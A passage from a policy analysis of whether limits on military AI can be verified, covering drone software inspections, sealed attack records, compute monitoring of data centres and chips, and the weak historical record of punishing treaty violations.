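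Even if the unit cooperates fully and the inspector correctly concludes that all 200 drones need an operator's approval, technicians can load a different program once the inspector leaves. If each update takes five minutes, ten technicians can convert the whole unit in under two hours. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who favours a ban, concedes that the army could quickly upload modified software after an inspection that found nothing wrong (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*).

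A chemical weapons inspector has a physical substance to sample, and no software update could have changed the CS in the Illinka grenade. Software "leaves nothing to weigh or count", according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Researchers are studying how neural networks work internally, but according to Fujimoto and Benz, the methods used so far do not yet give answers that the whole field would accept.

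Armed drones under the example treaty resemble tear gas, which a state may own but not use in war. Drones are harder to inspect, however, because identifying the chemical in a grenade is easier than telling whether a drone obeys limits on autonomy.

### Why an army would refuse a closer look

The army could let inspectors live on the base, read all the software and watch every update, which would catch most cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains that states rarely accept such inspections because any thorough enough to expose cheating may also show a rival how to win a war.

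Their model has two states. One might arm in secret, and the other might respond with an arms race or a war. Leaving out a factor for how much states discount the future, the first state will keep a deal if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict, which is the most the deal can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the cheating side would be with the new weapon than if the deal had collapsed, and k is the cost of the attempt.

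With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, k = 1 and G = 60, the deal holds only if the other side has at least a 44% chance of detecting the effort in each period. If the weapon is half as valuable (G = 30), an 11% chance is enough. This supports the critics' point that a treaty on a decisive weapon needs much better checking than one on a weapon of little use.

Inspections increase openness (τ), but in the model they can also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war. If the gain is too large, that state does better by breaking the deal and attacking, and no level of openness satisfies both sides.

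Coe and Vaynman also assume that arming takes long enough for the other side to react. A finished program stored on a server doesn't fit that assumption. Writing and testing the program does take time, so the best chance to catch cheating comes before the program is ready.

The cited history fits the theory reasonably well. Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships without inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspections. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it.

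Coe and Vaynman think Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he feared that the Americans would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office in charge of hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Coe and Vaynman disagree with the common view that he wanted to keep Iran unsure about his weapons, but he could have had both motives.

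A thorough inspector of the drone unit would learn which radio frequencies the drones use, how they resist jamming and which vehicles they recognise. An enemy could use all of this information within days.

The 1987 missile treaty suggests how inspectors could check a weapon without learning its other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty let inspectors monitor a production plant with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the details of permitted ones. Drone inspectors would need a similar test that revealed only whether a drone could attack a person without human approval.

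### When the legal and illegal versions look alike

Some technologies are much harder to limit than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 weapons technologies, asking whether outsiders can tell the military version of each from the civilian one and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the two versions look alike, inspectors need closer access. If the technology is also widely used, that access exposes many other secrets.

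Long-range missiles were easy on both counts by the 1970s, since they sat in silos while space rockets flew from well-known launch sites. Warships are in wide use but look nothing like freighters, so spies could check compliance. Chemical weapons come from the same industry as pesticides, but armies kept them in specialised units, so inspectors could visit without learning much about the rest of the army.

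Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination a "dead zone". They put five technologies in it, including cyber weapons and, from 2006, drones. The only arms control agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. In their example of a limit on armed drones, inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories to make sure nobody was secretly building armed ones, but they would also see how a country could expand production in wartime and which factories to bomb.

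They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too, and controls on it to fail. This is a forecast based on only five cases, and AI was not one of the 24 technologies they studied. But the example treaty is harder to verify than those cases in one respect, because its inspector has to tell a legal military drone from an illegal one when the two may be the same machine.

Jane Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control between enemies possible, according to New Books Network. Gorbachev's acceptance of inspections seems to fit this argument.

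### Proving which software a drone carries

Mittelsteadt proposes a narrower software inspection. Inspectors could examine some parts of the drone, including the firing system, and would assume that AI could be running in any part they can't examine. A short program would guard the firing system and accept orders to fire only from the human operator, though it might accept target coordinates from a navigation program. Inspectors would read only the guard program, which could be simple enough to understand.

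This would suit a large drone that drops bombs but work badly for the small ones in the example, because many of them attack by flying into the target. They may have no separate order to fire, so whatever steers the drone also makes the attack. Mittelsteadt himself expects existing weapons to need substantial redesign.

To show that nobody has changed the software since the visit, he suggests using a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. One common function turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters, and changing a single letter would produce a completely different code. Nobody can work back from the code to the file, so the inspector could record the hash of the drone's software without learning what was in it. If the hash were different at the next visit, the inspector would know that the software had changed.

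A country could cheat by installing the illegal program after the inspector left and restoring the legal one before the next visit. Mittelsteadt mentions a device on the drone that would continuously calculate and broadcast the hash, but calls it theoretical. An army at war would want its drones to broadcast as little as possible. Even an army that followed the rules would need a new inspection after every bug fix, because each fix changes the hash.

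Newer proposals try to build proof of compliance into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that could prove to other countries that a drone requires a human decision. If the chips only reported on the drone, its owner could switch off the reporting at any time. Chips that enforced the rule would be better, but an army might replace them when war broke out. The paper calls the idea "quite speculative" and leaves open how to turn a treaty rule into something a chip can check.

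*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a register that would tie each system's legal review to a particular version of its software. Hardware on a drone would enforce its mission plan, and the drone's authority to act would expire at set limits while it was out of contact. The drone would send back records of its decisions when it reconnected. The paper illustrates the design with a fictional search-and-rescue flight in the mountains and leaves lethal weapons for a later paper.

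Other recent work is also discouraging about verifying limits on AI in weapons. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices would face "severe political challenges", though it is much more hopeful about data centres. The six verification methods in Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, apply to projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas a drone carries perhaps one chip.

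### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann gave up on proving what a drone could do and proposed checking what it had done. Their scheme, which Altmann updated in 2024, works like this:

1. The control station records the video the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands, along with codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. The army keeps the recording. A device with a published design, which they call a "glass box", stores only the recording's hash and the time of the order to attack.
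3. The station sends the hash to a second glass box on the drone, which separately records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors collect the hashes regularly, either on visits or over a secure connection.
5. Months later, they pick some attacks at random, or because something looked suspicious, and ask for the recordings. If a recording produces the stored hash, nobody has altered it since the attack.

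The order from the station must also come before the shot. The scheme balances openness and security well, because the army hands over recordings only after they have lost their military value, and the hashes are useless to a spy. Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible, since armies already record their remote-controlled attacks.

Glass boxes are much weaker against a determined cheat. An army could keep a second set of drones without them and deny owning those drones. It could also say that shelling had destroyed an awkward recording, which would often be true. A matching hash shows that nobody changed the file later, but not that the operator really made a decision. If one person approved all 96 targets of an Atlas swarm in a minute, the recordings would be genuine even though the operator had spent an average of less than a second on each target.

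Gubrud and Altmann anticipated that last problem. They wanted the treaty to require that an operator take a clear action for each attack and that a commander have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine. But states would have to negotiate these new rules, and the September text in Geneva moved in the opposite direction.

Jamming makes verification even harder, because armies want autonomy most where the radio link fails, and there the hash may never reach the drone. A drone that destroys itself in the attack is supposed to send its data back to the station beforehand, which also requires a link. An honest army could therefore end up with many incomplete records, and a cheating army could blame jamming for the gaps in its own.

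This approach is still at the design stage. In 2024 Altmann still wanted engineers to test the devices in simulations before states tried them on hardware, and he wrote that researchers had not yet systematically studied ways to cheat.

### Watching the tests

An army would not trust a drone to choose human targets in battle without testing it first. Gubrud and Altmann think large-scale testing would be hard to conceal, which is probably their best argument against the software switch. Altmann wants observers at military exercises and inspections of bases. Both have precedents in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which used them to check tanks and artillery, and in the Vienna Document, a related agreement on military transparency that was still in force when he wrote.

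From the ground, though, observers would struggle to tell a drone that chooses its own target from one with a good pilot. The example treaty also bans only attacks on people without approval, so an army could legally test autonomous attacks on empty trucks. Teaching the same drone to attack a soldier might then take little more than new training images. Russia used this kind of gap when it combined two types of permitted test to develop its banned 9M729 missile.

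Some testing does not require a range, because developers can do part of it in simulation and a country at war can test weapons in combat.

### Counting what is visible

Inspectors have successfully checked limits on visible features, so a treaty could cap the number of drones, their size or their payload and ignore the software. The simplest version would ban armed drones, and inspectors would look for bomb bays, weapon mounts and guns. Altmann would prefer a ban but thinks it is too late, since around 40 countries already have armed drones and about 30 make them.

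A cap on large drones looks feasible because they are expensive and fairly easy to count. The naval treaties of the 1920s and the later limits on tanks worked on the same principle. A cap would not show whether any drone obeyed the rule about operators, but it would limit how much damage a secret software switch could do.

A cap on small drones in the unit under inspection would probably fail. Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn (2025) in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, and many small ones are hard to tell from civilian models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that an army could get around a ban on massive drone build-ups by rapidly converting a large civilian fleet. Range limits are no easier to verify, since a bigger battery can extend a drone's range.

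### Investigating after an attack

Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, thinks investigators should concentrate on what happens in combat. Armies lose huge numbers of drones, and the wreckage may contain flight logs and video. A drone with no way to receive commands almost certainly acted autonomously, while one with no AI chip probably did not. Sensor data might also show that drones reacted faster than any person could, or that hundreds of them adapted to events at once. Altmann suggests estimating how many operators a swarm would have needed and asking whether that number is realistic.

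Investigators already take drones apart to trace where the parts came from. Showing that a drone chose its own target is harder. A military drone may encrypt its data or destroy itself, and investigators seldom have a clean copy of its software for comparison. A government breaking the treaty could also slow its drones' reactions slightly to match human speed.

The best-known accusation of an autonomous attack came in a 2021 UN report, which alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. A senior Turkish defence official denied that anyone had used it that way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have such technology. The dispute was about whether a person had been in control, and the drone's known capabilities could not settle that.

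The side attacked by drones often knows whose they were but can't show how they chose their targets, which is the reverse of the OPCW's difficulty with gas in Ukraine.

Vaynman and Volpe think rules about behaviour are more promising than limits on technology, because outsiders can sometimes observe an attack without opening the weapon. They admit that, under such rules, other states can respond only after the damage is done.

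Insiders may be the best source of proof. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says whistleblower programmes are likely to be a key part of checking any AI treaty, and the strongest evidence about Biopreparat came from people who had worked there. Programmers, testers and technicians would all know about a hidden attack mode. But they may come forward too late. Pasechnik, who worked at Biopreparat, defected 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the BWC, and an army could convert the inspector's 200 drones in an afternoon.

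## Can limits on training and running large AI models be verified?

Limits on training leading general AI models would be easier to verify than limits on drone software, which an army can rewrite in an afternoon. Training such a model takes months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few manufacturers and together use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could therefore check a limit on compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, much as they check a limit on missile silos. But such a limit would miss most battlefield AI, which needs very little compute.

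### How large a run is before anyone notices

Engineers measure training in operations, the individual multiplications and additions that a chip performs. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers often use as a yardstick, can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second (a one followed by 15 zeros). In a real training run it sustains roughly a third of that, or 3.5 × 10^14. The number of chips a run needs is:

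chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds)

A training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days needs about 33,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the cluster uses about 46 megawatts. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are about two and a half times as fast and draw about 2 kilowatts each, measured the same way.

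| Training run | H100 chips | Power | Blackwell chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in 100 days | 33,000 | 46 MW | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| 10^25 operations in 100 days | 3,300 | 4.6 MW | 1,300 | 2.6 MW |
| 10^24 operations in 100 days | 330 | 0.46 MW | 130 | 0.26 MW |
| A drone's vision model, about 4 × 10^19 operations | 1, for 30 hours | 1.4 kW | 1, for 12 hours | 2 kW |

The last row is a rough estimate for training a program that recognises vehicles in camera images. It assumes the program needs 250 billion operations to examine one picture, a training step takes three times as many, and the developer shows it 100,000 pictures 500 times each. That is a fairly large vision model for a small drone, yet the biggest run in the table needs more than two million times as much computing.

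Satellites can identify the largest data centres in this table but not the smallest. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the limit at about 10 megawatts in *How to Catch a GPU*. Above that size, a data centre usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a small building. At one megawatt, it has the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and at 0.1 megawatts it fits in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

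Four proposed treaties would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A run at the lowest threshold would be invisible from space. A state could also hide a larger run by training more slowly. About 5,000 Blackwell chips, which draw 10 megawatts, could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about nine months.

### Six ways to check a data centre

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

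- the declared work really happened as declared;
- the declared work obeys the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large jobs;
- no large data centres are missing from the declaration.

A cheater will fake whichever claim is easiest to fake, so strong evidence for three of the claims is of little use if the evidence for the fourth is weak. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle confirm all four claims. They interviewed 18 experts to check their findings.

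| Layer | What it checks | How a state could evade it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Which code, data and model each chip ran | Break the chip's security, or build in a back door | Research, then new chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Encrypt the traffic, or hide work where no tap reaches | Research, and redesigned hardware for the best version |
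| Power meters and other sensors, with re-runs of sample work | Whether the chips did more than the owner declared | Make honest work look costlier than it is | Research, and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any of the four claims | Use a small, loyal team | Political consent |
| Interviews with staff | Any of the four claims | Coach people to lie | Political consent |
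| National intelligence | Any of the four claims, without the other side's help | Counter-intelligence | Nothing, but other countries may not trust the results |

### Chips that vouch for themselves

The first layer would give the most detailed evidence. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. Developers have already released a limited version of this. Chips could also stop working unless inspectors renewed their licences.

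Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough to verify such limits. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each side would also have to trust chips that the other had designed or made. Chipmakers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

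Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most, including counters that record a chip's operations and limits that the chip itself enforces, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough data centres have the new chips. After those five and a half to eight years, other countries may have their own advanced chip factories, which would make the new chips easier to avoid.

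### Network taps

A tap is a device that copies the data passing between chips. This data includes a company's most valuable secrets, so the company won't hand it over. In June 2026 Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, proposed that taps give inspectors only hashes, as Altmann's glass boxes for drones would, while the data centre keeps the data itself.

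Later the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to feed the matching data into a sealed room of computers. The computers would repeat the work and release only one of the answers both sides had agreed to allow, such as "complies".

Inspectors need to check only a very small share of jobs because a secret project consists of many jobs, all of which must escape detection. If inspectors check one job in 1,000 at random, and a state falsifies the records of 5,000 jobs, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%. This kind of check suits a data centre much better than a drone unit, whose communications can be jammed and records destroyed in combat.

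In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya aims for a system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors and is ready within weeks or months of an agreement. Nobody has yet built such a system in full. Cankaya also worries about honest mistakes, since a mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray. The treaty will collapse if inspectors treat every error as a violation, but if they excuse errors too readily, a cheat can blame a malfunction.

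### Power meters

Every operation costs energy, so a meter that the operator can't tamper with should limit how much secret work the chips can do. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how tight the limit is. An honest operation can cost anything between r_low and r_high, depending on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage. Inspectors must accept the top of that range as honest. If a cheat declares D operations and does them as cheaply as possible, the energy left over can pay for hidden ones:

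hidden operations ≤ [D × (r_high − r_low) + O] ÷ r_hidden

Here O is the energy saved on fans and idle equipment, and r_hidden is the energy used by each hidden operation. In an invented example where an honest operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, a hidden one uses 0.5, and O is zero, 100 declared operations leave enough energy for 80 hidden ones, provided the chips have time to spare.

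In the worst case measured on Nvidia's older A100 chips, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the energy of honest work could hide at least 41%. When the verifier had every extra capability that Kimpson and colleagues considered, including the ability to re-run declared work under the same conditions, the worst case fell to 5.9%.

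In a cluster of 33,000 H100s, even 5.9% would equal nearly 2,000 chips, enough to finish a secret run of 10^24 operations in about 17 days. Honest operators also add to the uncertainty, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run declared at 10^25 operations might really have taken 1.5 × 10^25.

### What the tests on real chips found

Inspectors could try to recognise training from the pattern of a chip's power draw instead of counting operations. During training, the chip works out how wrong the model's answers were, then updates the model's numbers, and its power draw dips briefly. Running a finished model (inference) does not include this update step.

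Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one H200, a slightly newer relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not been trained on.

The researchers then tried to hide the training. When tested on each trick after learning from the others, a classifier caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed small updates to part of the model into ordinary inference, and the classifier caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The tricks also slowed training by 28% to 69%, but a government that wanted a secret model badly enough would probably accept that.

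*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of cheating. The software learned what one chip's permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The result is impressive, but the method depends heavily on honest recordings to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson slipped 90 seconds of training into those recordings, the method could not detect one kind of hidden training at all, and no alarm showed that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to see the code while they made the recordings.

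False alarms could also be a serious problem in a large cluster. A single false alarm is too little data to estimate a reliable rate, but if every chip in a cluster of 33,000 produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 3,750 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips, which neither test tried.

### Checks that need only consent

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart focus more on what states could do soon. They argue that if a government lets inspectors into its data centres, the inspectors can count chips, install cameras and read code without waiting for a new generation of hardware. They think states could set up a chip registry and start counting chips in less than a year.

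One inexpensive proposal is to restrict the cables that connect AI chips. Inspectors could let groups of, for example, 128 chips communicate freely but allow very little data in or out of each group. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data about how to correct it, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send text. A company could therefore still run a chatbot, but it could not easily combine the groups for a big training run. Setting up the restrictions would take less than a year and would not require access to code.

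However, the limit might also block services that handle images and video, and researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart are much less optimistic about the other technical methods, estimating one to five years for re-running samples of declared work and two to five years for secure devices that monitor chips.

Staff can also reveal a secret project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly meet such staff in private, so that a government could not easily tell who had reported a violation. They also warn that AI may soon do much of the development work, leaving fewer people who could report one. Talking to a foreign inspector would also be extremely dangerous for anyone on a secret military project in Russia or China.

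### Money and pilots

Baker and colleagues found little research on these problems in early 2025. They counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of secure devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware. At $30,000 each, the 33,000 chips in the example above would cost about $1 billion, so the research money was roughly 1% of the cost of one large cluster.

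There has been some progress since. Amodo is building a pilot that will re-run work on a rack of H200s fitted with network taps, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo also hosted the chip in both probe tests.

The startup Lucid Computing is starting smaller, with two servers of eight H100s each. The company explains in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* that an independent team will attack its system without showing Lucid the test plan first, and that the results will be published whether or not they are favorable. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the pilots involve at most dozens of chips, and the attackers will have far less money and time than the Chinese or Russian state.

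### Data centres that nobody declares

This monitoring would miss a secret run at a site it doesn't cover. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden data centres the weakest point of any compute treaty. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings that housed only 15%, although it looked just for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. If each performed like an H100, a million chips could carry out 30 runs of 10^26 operations at once.

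New chips are much easier to follow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building. China also makes AI chips, so it would have to open its factories too. In an emergency, governments could stop production.

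Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because a state can spread a training run over many sites. A run that needs 100,000 chips could use 20 data centres with 5,000 each. They suggest this might cost 30% more, which a government could easily afford. A smuggled chip looks like any other computer part once it has left the warehouse, so tracking has to start at the factory.

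A state could also rent chips in a country that had not joined the treaty. Baker and colleagues see no purely technical answer, and suggest keeping advanced chips in countries that cooperate. A government that tried to hide a data centre completely, for example by putting it underwater, would probably have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and somebody there might reveal it.

### Better methods and copied models

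A limit on operations also becomes weaker every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^24 in a little over four years. The training would then fit on a few hundred chips, which satellites could not detect. A treaty could keep lowering its limit, but inspectors would then have to visit universities and small companies.

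A developer can save even more computing by copying a stronger model. In distillation, a company asks that model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The most computing-intensive training took place in somebody else's data centre, perhaps in another country, so the copier may stay well below the limit. Stealing the finished model takes even less computing, since the thief needs only the file. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI law, which applies extra duties above 10^25 operations, relies on companies' own figures and has no independent way to detect distillation.

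Inspectors could look for copying directly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests logging the data used in monitored training runs and scanning it for AI-written text. This might catch a careless copier, but a state could rewrite the text first or do the copying on unmonitored chips. The paper also describes a mixed strategy, in which a state does forbidden experiments on a small secret cluster and then uses what it learned in a large, declared run where every operation is properly accounted for.

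### Lawful models in military hands

For military AI, the biggest gap in verification comes after training ends. Suppose a Chinese company trains a general model under full inspection, and the inspectors correctly report that it broke no rule. The Chinese army can then adapt the model to summarise intercepted messages or suggest targets, using a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it, and run it on a few servers at a headquarters. Russia wouldn't have to train a large model, since it could download one.

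Baker and colleagues say their layers might check military limits, such as a ban on training large models with weapons data. But they concede that small models may be enough for many military tasks, and they leave small-scale use out of their study. The probe tests would not help either, because they only distinguish training, inference and other work. Using a model to plan air strikes is inference, as is using it to plan deliveries.

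Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a dangerous model's files locked in a few monitored data centres, where inspectors could see how people used the model. But an army using the model would have to send its secret questions to a building full of foreign monitoring equipment. An army that had bought the model for war would almost certainly refuse.

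## Which limits could hold between states that expect each other to cheat?

States that distrust each other can still keep a limit if cheating would gain them little, or if the other side would notice and respond in time. On military AI, the agreements that come closest to meeting these conditions are incident channels and advance notice of tests, neither of which removes any weapons. Limits that would matter more in a war look weaker, partly because governments have a poor record of punishing treaty-breakers.

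### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US government's arms control agency, thought experts worried too much about how to catch cheats. In a 1961 article he asked, "After detection—what?" His answer, quoted in Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, was that good inspectors won't deter a country that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response to its cheating.

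His reasoning fits a simple rule. Cheating pays when:

G > p × q × L

G is what a state gains by cheating, p is the chance that other states catch it, q is the chance that they then punish it, and L is what it loses if punished.

As an invented example, suppose G = 1 and L = 10. If p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the expected punishment is 0.1 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.3, which is less than G, so the state gains by cheating. If p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the expected punishment rises to 4, and the state does better by complying.

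Better inspections can't deter cheating if partners rarely punish it. If partners punished only 5% of detected violations (q = 0.05), the expected punishment would be 0.5 even with certain detection, and cheating would still be worthwhile.

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, separated military measures that restore the balance to what it would have been without a treaty from measures that go further. Under the rule, restoring the balance is a weak deterrent. If the injured state builds the banned weapon too, the cheat loses about what it gained, so L roughly equals G. Then p × q × L is smaller than G unless detection and response are both certain, and cheating is worthwhile as long as the attempt takes few resources. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He wanted governments to show in advance that they would spend more on defence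 and accept a faster arms race, but he doubted that they would.

### What happened after governments caught a cheat

The response to the 2018 Salisbury poisoning gives a rough idea of q. Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats it believed to be spies, and its allies joined in. The UK government's *Novichok nerve agent use in Salisbury* (2018) counts 143 expulsions by 26 countries, plus seven from Russia's mission to NATO.

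Chatham House, a London research institute, thought in 2018 that the expulsions had almost certainly damaged Russian spy networks for years. But it saw "minimal resort" to the kind of punishment that would discourage another attack. The day after Prime Minister Theresa May announced Britain's response, the Russian state gas company Gazprom launched a €750 million bond in London. A day later the Russian government issued $4 billion of its own bonds, and British investors made up almost half the buyers.

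Russia very probably poisoned Navalny in 2020, and if it did, the expulsions had not persuaded it to give up nerve agents. Britain did not sanction the GRU as a whole until December 2025, according to the UK government's *UK cracks down on Russian intelligence agency authorised by Putin*.

Russia can also use its Security Council veto to protect its allies. In 2015 it supported a joint UN-OPCW team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria, but it rejected the team's findings, which partly blamed the Syrian government (Arms Control Association, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*). On 16 November 2017 Russia cast its tenth veto on Syria, blocking a one-year extension of the team's work, while China abstained (UN News, *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*). The next day Russia vetoed a one-month extension that would only have allowed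 more time to negotiate (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, *UN Security Council Vetoes are Normalizing Chemical Warfare*, 2017).

No country has a veto in the OPCW's annual conference. In April 2021 its members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, the first time they had done this to any country (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the German broadcaster DW. The OPCW can't do much more by itself. It can't expel a member, though it can recommend joint measures to other states and refer grave cases to the UN (Syria Direct, *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights*).

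Reuters (2026) called the suspension of Syria's rights "largely symbolic", and Assad's government went on hiding weapons. DW reported that it had declared 26 sites and that the OPCW suspected about 100 more. OPCW members restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, after a new government had let inspectors set up a permanent presence (The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026)). Inspectors have since found a significant cache of undeclared weapons (Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026)). Syria changed course because its government fell. The threat of American air strikes in 2013 achieved more than the suspension, because it made Assad surrender the stocks he declared.

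The OPCW's members have been gentler with Russia. As of February 2026, according to FDD's *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny*, they had issued statements, kept Russia from co-chairing the Executive Council and formally asked it for clarification, but had not suspended its rights or opened a formal investigation.

OPCW members have also stopped electing Russia to the Executive Council. Russia lost its seat in 2023 with 65 votes, one short of the number it needed. According to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026), it got 51 votes in 2025 and 46 on 24 November 2026, its fourth defeat in a row, when Poland got 117 and Estonia 111. Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, blamed political blocs and "an unfair voting formula" (TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026)).

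Ukraine was still reporting gas attacks when members voted. By its counts, the attacks have become rarer since mid-2025, but a change in Russian tactics would explain the decline at least as well as the lost election would.

Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, studied four older cases: German rearmament after the First World War, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq's weapons after 1991 and North Korea's nuclear programme. Fear of a response prevented none of these violations, and only the one at Krasnoyarsk ended peacefully. They admit that their sample is skewed because they chose cases in which somebody had cheated. In three of the four, the violator cared more about cheating than the others did about stopping it. In the Krasnoyarsk case, the United States, acting alone, kept demanding compliance for over six years. They doubt that America's allies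 would have done the same if they had been parties to the treaty.

Since the 1980s, Western governments have accused Moscow, on strong evidence, of five major violations: the Krasnoyarsk radar, Biopreparat, the 9M729 missile, the Novichok poisonings and the use of gas in Ukraine. The radar is the only clear case in which their response made Moscow stop. That puts q, the chance that a detected violation is effectively punished, at about 0.2, or 0.4 if Yeltsin's decree against biological weapons counts as a second success. Five cases are too few for a more precise figure. If q is 0.2, the punishment has to be more than five times as large as the gain from cheating, even when detection is certain. China has too few proven violations for even a rough estimate.

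### How quickly a limit can disappear

The rule assumes that punishment comes in time to matter. Breakout, which means leaving or breaking a limit fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond, defeats that assumption. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). That notice was useful because missiles take much longer than six months to build in large numbers. But an army can drop a software limit in days, and it wouldn't have to announce it.

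*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) shows how even a limit on large models becomes easier to break over time. In its example, two countries agree to stop improving their best AI models when one is six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the weaker country secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models, and the leader would have that long to notice and respond. If both complied for a year first, that time would shrink to 8.6 months, and after two years to 5.7, because the weaker country would have so many more chips.

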